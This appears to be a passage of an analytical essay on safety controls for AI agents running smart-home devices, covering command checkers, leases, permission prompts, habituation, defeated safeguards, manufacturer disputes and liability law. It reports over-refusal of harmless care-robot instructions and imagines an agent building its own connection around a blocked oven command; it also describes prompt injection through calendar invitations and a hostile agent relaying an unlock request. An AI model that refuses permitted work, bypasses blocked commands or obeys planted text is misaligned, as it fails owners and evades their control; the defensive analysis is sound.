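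The test used 390 recorded voice commands and a home whose devices were represented by LEDs. The gatekeeper stepped in on about 9 percent of the commands from a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, and about 8 percent with a version half that size. Hewitt sorted the larger model's 35 blocked commands by error:

- 16 used a setting that the device didn't have, such as "locked" for a window that can only open and close.
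- 12 invented a feature.
- 5 gave a number outside the permitted range.
- 2 named a device that didn't exist.

Most of these commands would have failed anyway, so the 9 percent is not a rate of dangerous commands. The most worrying example was a request to set the air conditioner to 95, which the model passed on as asked, although the permitted range was 14 to 35 °C. If the speaker meant Fahrenheit, 95 °F is exactly 35 °C, which the gatekeeper would have allowed.

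A fixed checker like the gatekeeper enforces only the values someone wrote down. It can't protect the infant in the overheated bedroom, because Hewitt's sample file lets the heating go up to 35 °C. It would also accept the unlocked garage, since "unlocked" is a valid state for a garage lock.

The gatekeeper can also approve part of a command. If the model sends "on" and "95" together, the gatekeeper may block the number and let "on" through, so the device starts at its previous temperature setting. That is tolerable for an air conditioner, but a portable heater should get both settings or neither. Hewitt suggests changing out-of-range values to the nearest permitted one, which would save users some corrections. This seems unwise for heating, because a mistaken request for 95 would become a valid command for 35.

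Leaving out a tool is simpler than checking its commands. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, the agent had no tools for the part of Home Assistant that controls the operating system. When the researchers asked for information from that part, the agent tried the tools it had and failed. Neither this limit nor Google's ban on unlocking through Home MCP depends on the agent's judgment.

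### One command through a lease check

*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses leases, short-lived permissions that each cover a particular action. Unlike a permanent list of permitted values, leases can reflect whether anyone wants the heater on tonight. A main agent talks to the user and issues leases, and managing agents control groups of devices. Each device sits behind an adapter, a small fixed program that refuses any command without a valid lease.

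Suppose someone says at 10 p.m. that the bedroom is cold. The lease might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Who may use it | The agent that manages the heating |
| Device | Bedroom heater |
| Operation and range | Set temperature, 16 to 22 °C |
| Version of the home's records | Latest at 10:00 p.m. |
| Version of the policy | Latest at 10:00 p.m. |
| Expiry | 10:01 p.m. |
| Reason | The user asked for a warmer bedroom |

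The command then goes through four stages:

1. The managing agent loads the current state of the home and the household's policy.
2. It proposes setting the bedroom heater to 21 °C, but it can't send the command yet.
3. The main agent checks the proposal against the latest records, the user's request and the policy, and issues the lease.
4. The managing agent sends the command and the lease to the heater's adapter. The adapter compares them and passes the command on, and another agent records the result.

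If the managing agent sent 35 instead of 21, the adapter would refuse because the lease allows at most 22. It would also refuse a command for the heater in the infant's room, or the original command at 10:05. If someone turned the heater off at 10:00:30 and the system recorded it, the lease would refer to outdated records, so the managing agent would have to ask for a new lease.

Zhan and colleagues tested the system with real lights, speakers, a camera and a television, but no heater or lock. It rejected all five outdated commands and all five expired or invalid leases, and it didn't refuse any valid commands. Checking a lease took less than a hundredth of a millisecond, while a whole request typically took 8 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the language models. Five trials are more convincing for fixed code, which gives the same answer every time, than they would be for a model's judgment.

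The third stage is the weak point because the main agent is itself a language model (the prototype used Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro). If the main agent misinterprets the user's request and issues a lease for 35 °C, the adapter will honor it. The household's policy can limit values, and it would be safer for ordinary code to enforce those limits when the agent issues a lease. The design also assumes that agents may crash but never act maliciously, so the tests don't show what happens if an attacker controls the main agent.

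### Policies, and commands that no rule covers

Researchers made Gemini operate home devices by planting text in calendar invitations, and Google later deployed protections against such attacks. A checker that examines only the command can't distinguish one the owner requested from one prompted by text in an invitation.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that tracks where a command came from. It uses mandatory access control, so neither the agent nor its model can change the rules. Someone first labels each tool by how sensitive it is, whether it reads or changes something, and whether its output can be trusted. SEAgent then records which tools and other agents fed information to the agent before each action. One rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive change after the agent has read untrusted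 outside material. Under other rules, SEAgent can ask the user, who may refuse, allow the action once or always allow that pattern.

In one example, an untrusted web browsing agent tells a second agent, which controls a smart lock, to open the door. Although the lock agent is trustworthy, SEAgent traces the request to the browsing agent and blocks it. No attack in two collections of simulated attacks succeeded against SEAgent, while 39 percent of those in one collection succeeded against an unprotected agent. The researchers wrote the rules with these kinds of attack in mind, so the results don't show whether the rules would stop other kinds.

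The rule would also block some actions that people want. An owner might say, "If my sister messages that she's outside, unlock the door." SEAgent would refuse because the message is untrusted outside material and unlocking is highly sensitive. Refusing is probably right for a front door, and the owner could approve the unlocking from a phone instead.

Each label covers a whole tool, so limiting a value such as a temperature requires a separate rule. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the action.

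Cedar, a language for writing permission policies, denies any request that no rule permits. *Childproofing the Control Plane*, an article from February 2026, shows how Cedar could control an agent's access to Home Assistant. Each request specifies the agent, the action, the device and facts such as the time. One sample rule lets the agent set the bedroom temperature only in the evening and only when someone is home. Other sample rules forbid the agent to unlock doors or disable automations. The author had not yet connected the parts, so the article has no test results.

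The default matters because people make mistakes when they write rules. The article lists "cover.open_cover", the Home Assistant action that opens both garage doors and blinds, but its sample rule for the garage forbids "garage.open_door". If the software passed on Home Assistant's name for the action, the rule would never match. Cedar would still block the command because no rule permits it, whereas SEAgent would allow it by default. But Cedar's protection could be lost if the owner later permitted "cover.open_cover" for every device so that the agent could open the blinds.

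Under *Mesa-core*'s default rules for a home, an agent may use lights freely, may not touch locks or alarm panels, and has to ask about everything else. If several rules apply, the library uses the strictest, and it denies anything it can't verify. It also supports limits on values and times, such as a maximum speaker volume after 10 p.m. The library only returns an answer and never contacts Home Assistant itself, so, as with IoTGuard, the software that asks for permission has to stop any denied command.

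### Harmless commands refused

A check that blocked every command would never miss a danger, so the rate of false refusals is as important as the number of attacks stopped, but many tests don't include it. Hewitt discusses the risk that the gatekeeper will reject legitimate commands, but the evaluation can't measure how often this happens because it first applies the gatekeeper's own rules to the expected answers. A refusal caused by an overly strict rule therefore counts as correct.

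Measured rates of false refusals vary widely. Ji and colleagues ran SEAgent on 214 harmless tasks, mostly office work, and it wrongly blocked two. Both times, the agent had looked something up in Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. An earlier system, IsolateGPT, wrongly blocked between 5 and 18 percent, depending on how many tools a task needed.

Models can refuse harmless instructions even when no outside check blocks them. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as the controller of a care robot. Most of the models rarely refused harmless instructions, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5 percent of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9 percent. Models that refused harmless instructions more often weren't reliably better at refusing harmful ones. Anthropic has since released newer models,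 so these percentages may not apply to current versions of Claude.

A system that is good at rejecting invalid commands can still be poor at carrying out valid ones. *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (2026) describes a two-stage filter that catches requests for devices or functions the home doesn't have. With the filter, the system got only 50.4 percent of valid single-device commands exactly right, which was worse than without it.

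Even a low rate of wrongly blocked commands adds up, because nearly all commands are harmless. In the earlier illustration, an agent sends 10 commands a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. Over a year, a check that catches every dangerous command but wrongly blocks 5 percent of the rest would stop about 4 dangerous commands and 182 harmless ones. If the check applied only to the riskiest tenth of commands, and these included all the dangerous ones, it would wrongly block about 18 a year. Exempting devices such as lamps and thermometers therefore spares the household more wrongly blocked commands than a small improvement in the checker would.

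### What simulated homes leave out

In the simulator behind *SMH-Bench*, a valid command changes the device's state and an invalid one changes nothing. Real devices can also accept a command and fail to carry it out, so an agent may score well in the simulator without ever having had to detect such a failure.

Simulated tests also catch only the harms that someone thought to check for. The toast task in Sadhu and colleagues' benchmark requires the toaster to be off at the end. An agent that runs the toaster under a hanging curtain and then turns it off still passes, unless the task also checks for that hazard.

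A low rate of harm can reflect clumsiness. The agents in *Look Before You Jump In* caused harm in only 8.6 percent of the electrical scenes, partly because they refused more than half of them and partly because they rarely got the tip of a tool into the outlet. An agent that controls connected devices doesn't need this dexterity, since it can turn on a heater with a message as short as the one that turns on a lamp.

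The tests with real devices avoided locks and heaters, which matter most here. The results for those devices come from simulators, which have no resident who might smell scorching or hear the front door open.

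## Experiments and field data: how people treat prompts and safety limits

Asking for confirmation works only if someone reads the request before tapping "allow", which tests of agents in simulated homes can't show.

Experiments can measure how attention changes as prompts repeat, and field data show what people do in ordinary use. But the studies of prompts cover browsers, phones and software agents, so they apply to locks and heaters only by analogy. The smoke alarm figures come from real homes but are not specific to connected devices, and the machine guard figures come from factories.

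### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that repeats. After seeing a warning, the brain keeps a rough model of it and pays less attention to later warnings that match. This happens automatically, regardless of how dangerous the situation is. For example, the hundredth prompt to unlock the front door looks like the previous 99, even if a stranger is outside this time.

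Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain imaging in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* and found that visual processing dropped sharply at only the second exposure to a warning.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed the effect for longer in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. Fifteen people spent half an hour a day in a brain scanner for five days, rating the severity of computer warnings. Their attention fell within each session and partly recovered overnight, but still declined over the week.

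The same team then ran a field experiment with 102 students, who installed and ranked three phone apps each weekday for three weeks. The team had built the app store and controlled its warnings. Some apps requested one of four forbidden permissions, such as deleting the user's photos, and every student had passed a quiz on which permissions were forbidden. At first the students rejected 87 percent of the forbidden requests. By the end, those who always saw the same style of warning rejected 55 percent.

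The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, and a busy home agent could easily show more. They also knew the rule, so ignorance doesn't explain the decline. Some may have kept reading but concluded that the warnings didn't matter, since nothing bad happened when they ignored one. Owners could reach the same conclusion about an agent's prompts if the agent is nearly always right.

People can also overlook prompts they rarely see. According to *The Fog of Warnings*, habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings. A user may therefore give little attention to a request to disarm the alarm if it looks like a notification that the laundry is done.

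### Browser warnings

People heed some warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt analyzed more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox displayed in 2013. Users continued past 7 percent of Firefox's malware warnings and 23 percent of Chrome's. For warnings about a website's security certificate, which browsers use to verify the site's identity, they continued past 33 percent in Firefox and 70 percent in Chrome.

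Users may have learned to trust malware warnings more than certificate warnings, because malware warnings were almost always correct, while many certificate warnings came from harmless mistakes by a site's owner. The gap between the browsers probably has several causes, including that Firefox stored exceptions permanently by default, while Chrome repeated the warning.

Weinberger and Felt, in *A Week to Remember*, tested that explanation on 1.6 million certificate warnings in Chrome. They randomly assigned users to different storage periods:

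| Chrome remembered the decision for | Warnings heeded | Users who later changed their minds |
|---|---|---|
| One browser session | 56% | 16% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
| Three months | 75% | 26% |

The last column covers people who had overridden a warning and heeded it when it reappeared. Google chose one week as a compromise.

The improvement in the middle column doesn't prove that people read more carefully. Suppose someone leaves one suspicious site but visits another nine times despite the warning. If the browser warns every time, this person overrides 90 percent of warnings. If it saves the first decision for each site and doesn't warn again, the same behavior produces a rate of 50 percent.

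### How often people approve an agent's requests

The largest published figures on agents concern Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approved 93 percent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

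If nearly all requests are harmless, a high approval rate isn't evidence of carelessness. To test whether people notice a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

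Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with that automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people would probably look harder at a request to unlock their own front door. People who reach 50 prompts in a session may also be the ones who click fastest, which would exaggerate the effect of repetition.

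Code review shows a similar trend over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 people. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer comments on individual lines. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, so a general relaxation of standards probably doesn't explain the rise. The reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more, but that wouldn't help them identify a bad change.

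People outside software were more careful in a short test. In Yan's simulated day, participants who decided on each of the 18 actions separately spent about 8 seconds on each prompt and refused most of the actions that went beyond the task. Approval varied widely by action, as 88 percent approved an unnecessary call to the airport but only 35 percent approved permanently deleting an old timesheet. The exercise took about 11 minutes, so it doesn't show how carefully the same people would read prompts in their third week of use.

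Many users eventually turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had allowed actions without review.

People who turn off prompts may still supervise the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often than newer users did, but also interrupted the agent more often. Relying on interruption can work for an hour-long programming task, but it works badly for a lock, which opens before anyone can step in.

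### Forty prompts a day

Suppose, for illustration, that a home agent asks for approval 40 times a day and that 1 request in 1,000 is wrong.

- Requests: 40 × 365 = 14,600 a year.
- Wrong requests: 14,600 ÷ 1,000 = 14.6 a year.
- Wrong requests that get through if the user approves 93 percent without looking: 14.6 × 0.93 ≈ 13.6 a year.

This assumes the user's few refusals are random, which is pessimistic. But if the user caught wrong requests as often as Anthropic's testers did, 12.6 a year would still get through.

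Suppose 2 of the 40 daily requests are high-risk, such as turning on a heater, and the same share of them is wrong. The agent could send the other 38 commands unattended.

| Who gets asked, and how often they refuse a wrong request | Prompts a year | Wrong high-risk commands carried out | Wrong low-risk commands carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about everything, refuses 7% | 14,600 | 0.68 | 12.9 |
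| Asked about high-risk only, refuses 7% | 730 | 0.68 | 13.9 |
| Asked about high-risk only, refuses 17% | 730 | 0.61 | 13.9 |
| Asked about high-risk only, refuses 50% | 730 | 0.37 | 13.9 |

Removing 95 percent of the prompts barely reduces safety. Each year it adds about one wrong lamp or song and, at 8 seconds a prompt, saves the household about 31 hours. But it doesn't stop any more dangerous commands unless people read the remaining prompts more carefully. Even if people refused half of the wrong high-risk commands, a million such homes would still carry out about 365,000 of them a year. A temperature limit or a thermal cut-out therefore has to prevent much of the harm, because it doesn't depend on people staying attentive.

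### Disabled alarms and defeated guards

People also disable physical protections that annoy them. According to NFPA figures from 2015, batteries were missing or disconnected in 46 percent of US home fires in which a smoke alarm was present but failed to operate. Nuisance alarms were the leading reason for disconnection. Safety+Health's *Nearly 60 percent of home fire deaths involve missing, malfunctioning smoke alarms* reports a later analysis of fires from 2012 to 2016, which put the share at 43 percent.

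These percentages are shares of the alarms that failed, not of all alarms. Alarms were present but failed in 8 percent of reported home fires, so roughly 4 percent of those fires involved a failed alarm with missing or disconnected batteries. That is still serious because working alarms cut the risk of dying in a home fire by 60 percent, according to Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024).

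NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* reports that smoke alarms wired to the mains operated in 94 percent of fires large enough to trigger them, compared with 81 percent for battery-powered alarms. This may be partly because wired alarms are harder to silence by disconnecting their power, but homes with wired alarms may also differ in other ways.

Factory workers defeat machine guards for similar reasons. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) cites a 2006 German study that found people had defeated about 37 percent of protective devices on machinery, temporarily or permanently. This happened on new machines as well as old ones. According to IFA, the German accident insurers' research institute, the study covered metalworking firms in 2004 and 2005, so the figure is old and specific to one industry. DGUV, the insurers' association, reports that safety experts in several industries still see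 tampering.

Some overrides at home leave no obvious trace. An owner tired of a garage door's false stops could mount its two light-beam sensors on a shelf, facing each other. The opener would then always detect a clear doorway, and an agent closing the door remotely could not tell that the protection was gone.

Thermostat overrides are a milder case. Some utilities raise customers' thermostat settings by a few degrees on hot afternoons to reduce demand, and residents can usually turn them back down. Residents who do this are rejecting a limit on comfort or cost, so their overrides aren't evidence that people ignore danger. Neither the smoke alarm figures nor the machine survey measures how common thermostat or garage overrides are.

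### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Reasonable evidence supports asking less often, although it is weaker than the browser figures suggest. Vance and colleagues cite a 2014 online experiment in which showing a dialog more often cut the proportion of people who immediately noticed a change in it to about a third. The decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with that result. In Yan's study, however, fewer prompts didn't make people stricter over a few minutes. People who received 10 prompts approved 46 percent of the overreaching actions, compared with 40 percent for those who received all 18.

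Agents can ask for permission less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an 84 percent cut in Claude Code's prompts when the agent worked in a sandbox, a restricted area where it could act without asking. The household equivalent would be letting an agent control a fixed set of lamps and adjust the heating between 16 and 23 °C without asking. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median user saw fewer than one warning a week when Chrome tested new warnings about unencrypted sites. A home agent that asked only about doors, ovens and heaters might come close to that rate in some households.

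Prompts should also state what will happen. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 involved prompts that showed a command without its effect. A parent who sees "Heat the nursery to 35 °C until 6 a.m." can spot a problem that "Allow climate control?" would hide. Weinberger and Felt mention that an overhaul of the text and design of Chrome's certificate warning raised the share of people heeding it by 25 percentage points. But plain wording isn't enough by itself. Yan's prompts described every action in everyday language, including the amount of money or the recipient, and people still approved many actions that nobody had asked for.

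For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend making it clearer whether an action can be reversed. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may simply be tired. An agent would make this mistake if it offered "always allow" after the user approved unlocking the door for the tenth time.

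Changing a warning's appearance has the best experimental support. In the three-week app study, students whose warnings kept changing in color, symbol or animation rejected 87 percent of the forbidden requests at the start and 76 percent at the end, 21 points more than students with fixed warnings. Their rejection rate fell more slowly, but it was still falling. In a home, constant redesign might confuse people who rely on a familiar layout, and it would make a fake prompt harder to recognize. It may be enough to give dangerous commands a look or gesture that no ordinary notification shares. *The Fog of Warnings* supports this approach with two field experiments and a brain-imaging study.

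The evidence for a delay with an undo button is only indirect. The Chrome users who later heeded a warning they had once overridden show that some people decide differently when given a second chance. A heater could wait two minutes before starting, with a "cancel" button on everyone's phone. For a door, the delay has to come before it unlocks. A delay helps only if somebody looks at the phone before it ends.

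Approval at the device is promising because the person may be able to check the conditions there before approving. A person at the oven can look inside, but someone at a front door needs a window or a camera to see the other side, and for a burglar alarm there may be nothing to see. More effort alone doesn't seem to deter people. Akhawe and Felt found that 84 percent of Firefox users who had made the first two clicks to pass a certificate warning also made the third. None of these studies tested approval at a device, and the machine survey shows that people standing right next to a hazard still defeat protections that slow them down.

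### Overrides with good reasons

Many of these overrides are reasonable rather than careless. Weinberger and Felt believe that false certificate warnings are much more common than real attacks, so a person who ignores one is usually right. UL's *Smoke Alarm Messages for Fire Safety Professionals* (2024) names cooking as the leading source of the nuisance alarms that cause people to disable smoke alarms. Someone whose alarm sounds whenever they cook is right to think that it often sounds without a fire, but removing the battery is still dangerous.

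Poor design is often to blame when people tamper with machine safeguards. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) attributes most tampering to protection that doesn't fit how people use the machine. A guard may make it difficult or impossible to clean the machine or clear a fault, and workers then see it as harassment. KANBrief makes the same point about machines that lack a safe way to set them up.

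Connected homes can have the same problem, particularly for disabled people. A door that relocks after 30 seconds may trap a wheelchair user halfway through a delivery, and a 23 °C heating limit may be too low for someone frail. If the only way around such a limit is to turn off relocking or save a PIN in the agent's memory, people will reasonably do that and lose the protection completely. A two-minute relock time, or a separate limit for one room, would keep most of the protection.

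Designers could find such cases by asking users. In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Malkin and Egelman (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 browser users as they responded to real warnings, to learn why they had heeded or ignored them. A home platform could ask one similar question when somebody disables a limit. If someone answers that the leak sensor shuts off the water every time the floor is mopped, the household needs a better-placed sensor more than another warning.

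A system can accommodate these reasons without letting the agent override anything. Many smoke alarms, for example, have a button that silences them for a few minutes before they reactivate automatically. A person who has burned toast can press it, and the agent doesn't need access to it.

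## Disputes over manufacturers' limits: third-party access, custom firmware and liability

When owners get around a limit, some manufacturers have closed their servers to unofficial software or threatened the people who write it. This affects agents because Home Assistant reaches many devices through integrations that volunteers wrote without the manufacturer's help. If a company blocks an integration, any agent that depends on it also loses access to the device.

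Case reports record what each side said and how a dispute ended. They can't show how often manufacturers restrict access, because companies that tolerate plug-ins rarely make the news.

### Chamberlain's garage doors

Chamberlain Group makes garage door openers that owners control through its myQ app. Home Assistant had supported them through Chamberlain's servers since February 2017. For months in 2023, volunteers repeatedly repaired the integration after Chamberlain blocked it.

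That October, the company's chief technology officer confirmed that the blocking was deliberate. Phillips (2023), in *A Message About our Decision to Prevent Unauthorized Usage of myQ*, gave performance and reliability as the reasons. According to a November update, unofficial apps accounted for 0.2 percent of users but more than half of the traffic.

Chamberlain claimed over 10 million users, so 0.2 percent is about 20,000 people. If they produced half the traffic, each generated on average about 500 times as much as an ordinary user. That is plausible, because a phone app usually checks whether the door is open when someone opens the app, while an integration checks all day.

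Home Assistant's *Removal of MyQ integration* (2023) gives the developers' side of the dispute. Chamberlain never officially answered them. Its approved partners pay for access, which an open-source project couldn't afford, and the developers also objected to a fee for letting people control their own garage doors. They removed the integration that December and recommended ratgdo, a small device that connects to the opener with three wires and doesn't use Chamberlain's servers. The block took traffic off those servers, but owners who bought a ratgdo could still control their doors with third-party software.

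Phillips didn't mention physical safety, although it was an obvious argument for Chamberlain to make. Chamberlain Group's *License and Terms of Use* warns owners never to let children operate myQ devices, because of the risk of serious injury or death. An agent that closes the door for anyone who asks could easily let a child operate it.

### Haier's ovens and hobs

In January 2024, Haier Europe demanded that developer Andre Basche take down a Home Assistant plug-in he had written as a hobby. The plug-in could control ovens, induction hobs, fridges and air conditioners, according to Vumetric's *Haier hits Home Assistant plugin dev with takedown notice* (2024). Hackaday's *Haier Threatens Legal Action Against Home Assistant Plugin Developer* (2024) reported that Basche considered deleting it, mostly because of the cost of a legal defense.

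Basche explains in *Takedown Notice FAQs* (2024) that the appliances communicate only with Haier's servers, so the plug-in had to use those servers too. The plug-in checked each appliance every 5 seconds, or 17,280 times a day, even when it was not in use. He conceded that this was "a bit much" and asked Haier to suggest an interval. Checking once a minute would have cut the traffic by 92 percent.

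After a wave of bad publicity, Morbello, Haier Europe's head of brand and IoT, wrote to Basche that the plug-in had substantially increased the company's use of Amazon's cloud, and proposed a call about making it more efficient. According to a post in the forum thread *Haier hits Home Assistant plugin dev with takedown notice*, Haier then withdrew its demand. The plug-in's code was still online that June.

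Haier's American business had distanced itself from the demand. Its GE Appliances brand had offered a local interface for years, according to Hackaday's *Haier Europe Eases Off On Legal Threat And Seeks Dialogue* (2024). Checking an oven over the home network incurs no cloud fees for the manufacturer, so the expense Morbello described came partly from Haier Europe's own design.

Mazda had made a similar demand about its cars three months earlier, and the developer of that integration complied. Home Assistant's *Removal of Mazda Connected Services integration* (2023) reports that the project removed the integration the day after learning of Mazda's letter. No court ruled on either demand, so publicity and legal costs probably explain the different outcomes better than the merits of the claims do.

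### Bambu Lab's printers

In January 2025, Bambu Lab announced a new authentication scheme for controlling its 3D printers, which melt plastic with a hot nozzle and often run unattended for hours. Within days, people had extracted the security certificate and private key from the scheme's new tool, according to Hackaday's *Bambu Lab Tries To Clarify Its New Beta Authentication Scheme* (2025).

In 2026, a developer named Pawel Jarczak modified OrcaSlicer, an open-source program that prepares models for printing, to restore its access to Bambu Lab's printers through the company's cloud. Tom's Hardware reported in *Developer re-enables 3D printer features that Bambu Lab disabled* that he closed the project after legal threats from the company. PC Gamer reported that Bambu relied on the US ban on circumventing access controls.

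Bambu Lab defended itself in *Setting the record straight on Cloud Access and Community*, arguing that Jarczak's version identified itself to the servers as Bambu's own program, that unauthorized traffic had already caused outages, and that an open-source license for code doesn't include a right to use a private cloud. Owners could still control their printers over the home network.

Geerling replied in *Bambu Lab is abusing the open source social contract* that the modified program used Bambu's published code word for word. Another critic, Louis Rossmann, put the program back online and dared the company to sue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Louis Rossmann taunts Bambu Lab by hosting banned 3D Printer firmware fork*.

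Bambu is right that it may decide who uses its servers. Its security argument is weaker, because a server that identifies programs only by the name they send can't keep out an attacker, who will send the right name. Fabbaloo's *Bambu Lab Cloud Access Dispute Highlights Tensions With Open Source Community* gives a better reason for restriction, that Bambu could have to pay for the damage if someone attacked printers through its cloud. That is a reason to check who owns each printer and to limit what a remote command can do, but taking down one hobbyist's program does neither.

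Owners disagreed with each other too. Under the forum version of Bambu Lab's statement *Setting the Record Straight on Cloud Access and Community*, a reply accusing the company of wanting control over users' machines got 80 likes, while two replies pointing out that local control already existed got 35 and 30. People who post on a manufacturer's forum during a dispute are not typical customers.

### A vacuum, an AI coding agent and 7,000 strangers' homes

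In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI robot vacuum with a game controller. He used Claude Code to work out how DJI's app communicated with its servers and built his own app. About 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries responded to it, and he could watch their cameras and listen through their microphones, according to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026).

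He had logged in with his own vacuum's token. DroneXL (2026) traces the problem to DJI's message server, which let any logged-in program read every vacuum's traffic.

The security hole was in DJI's server, and anyone with worse intentions could have used it. A manufacturer could cite this incident as proof that unofficial apps are dangerous, but banning them would only have made it less likely that a harmless person found the hole first.

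The case also suggests that legal threats will become less effective. Basche needed a few days and real skill to rebuild Haier's messages by hand. If an owner can get a coding agent to do that work, a manufacturer gains little from making one developer take down one plug-in. If the official connection blocks a command to start the oven, an agent that can write code and has the owner's password may even try to build another connection without being told to, and a limit that exists only in the manufacturer's app won't stop it.

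### Which limits survive

Open-source software can replace different parts of a manufacturer's system. Basche's plug-in replaced Haier's phone app but still used Haier's cloud. *Bambuddy Says Bye To Bambu Lab Cloud Services* (Papp, 2026) describes Bambuddy, which runs on the owner's computer and replaces Bambu Lab's cloud service. In both cases, the manufacturer's program keeps running inside the device. Custom firmware goes further because the owner erases that program and installs another.

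| Limit | New app, same cloud | New app, no cloud | Custom firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and confirmations in the maker's app | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Checks on the maker's server | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Arming step and maximum temperature in the device's program | Kept | Kept | Lost unless the new program includes them |
| Software cut-out on the same chip | Kept | Kept | Lost unless the new program includes it |
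| Cut-out on a separate circuit | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Thermal fuse or tip-over switch | Kept | Kept | Kept |

If a smart plug's original firmware cuts the power when the current exceeds 13 amps, custom firmware has to do the same, and whoever installs it should check that it does before plugging in a heater. Any safety evaluation of the original firmware does not cover the custom version.

A wired add-on such as ratgdo, like the hobbyist's relay described earlier, should leave the door's reversing mechanism working, but it may not give the warning before an unattended closing. An owner can check for the warning by standing in the garage and closing the door remotely once.

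Custom firmware can also add protection. An owner could write firmware that ignores "on" commands between midnight and 6 a.m., or that turns a heater off after 40 minutes regardless of what an agent sends. Few manufacturers offer a separate limit for agents, so for now custom firmware may be the only way to build one into the device.

These disputes involve a small share of connected-device owners, but not a trivial number of people. Home Assistant's developers estimated in 2025 that about 2 million households used it. Bambu counts 734 modified versions of its printing software besides OrcaSlicer. Custom firmware users are harder to count because they can install it without telling anyone.

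### European law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An oven sold before then stays under the 1985 rules. Someone who suffers injury or property damage has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The new directive counts software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software, so it covers the company behind an agent. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider how it can be expected to work with other products connected to it. They can order a company to disclose evidence such as command logs, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

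A manufacturer remains responsible for defects in software it still controls, including a missing security update. Anyone else who substantially modifies a product and then puts it on the market or into service takes on the manufacturer's liability for the modification. A shop that sold plugs with custom firmware would take on that liability. Connecting an app to an unmodified oven probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification.

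Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected products to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. They have the same deadline for a first report of a severe security incident. Both duties cover products already on the market. Azdoufal's discovery might not have triggered the duty to report an exploited vulnerability, since he wasn't a malicious attacker. Most of the act's other requirements, such as secure default settings and security updates for a support period of usually at least five years, start on December 11, 2027.

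Manufacturers may cite the act when they block unofficial apps, because it requires protection against unauthorized access. But the act doesn't classify an owner's own software as unauthorized.

Since September 2025, the Data Act has given owners a right to the data from their connected products, including the right to have the manufacturer send it to another company. Products placed on the market after September 12, 2026, must also make the data directly accessible where that is relevant and technically feasible. The right does not extend to controlling the product. An owner could demand the oven's temperature readings for use in Home Assistant, but Haier could still refuse an "on" command from the same software. For an agent, this is close to having Matter's View privilege without its Operate privilege.

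### American law

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Plaintiffs usually argue that the product had a design defect, a manufacturing defect or inadequate warnings. A manufacturer can often defend itself by showing that someone modified the product, though in many states this defense fails if the modification was foreseeable.

Courts haven't settled whether software alone is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over Character.AI's chatbot app go ahead, but that early ruling doesn't bind other courts.

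Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits circumventing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including device software. LWN's *Chamberlain v. Home Assistant* (2023) describes how Chamberlain tried to use this law against a rival's garage remotes nearly 20 years before the myQ dispute. The company lost on appeal in 2004 because the judges saw no connection between opening a garage door and infringing copyright.

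Exemptions that run until October 2027 let owners circumvent such locks to diagnose, maintain or repair consumer devices and home appliances. They cover making a broken oven work as it originally did, but probably not giving an agent control of it. They also don't allow anyone to distribute circumvention tools, so an owner may be allowed to do a repair but have no legal way to get the software for it.

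### The oven fire

Suppose a woman in an EU country buys a connected oven in 2027 and links it to an agent through a volunteer's unofficial plug-in. One morning she enables remote start. Her son later puts a plastic tray in the oven. That afternoon she asks the agent for a lasagna recipe, and it also preheats the oven to 220 °C. The tray catches fire, the fire spreads to a neighbor's apartment, and the neighbor sues everyone involved.

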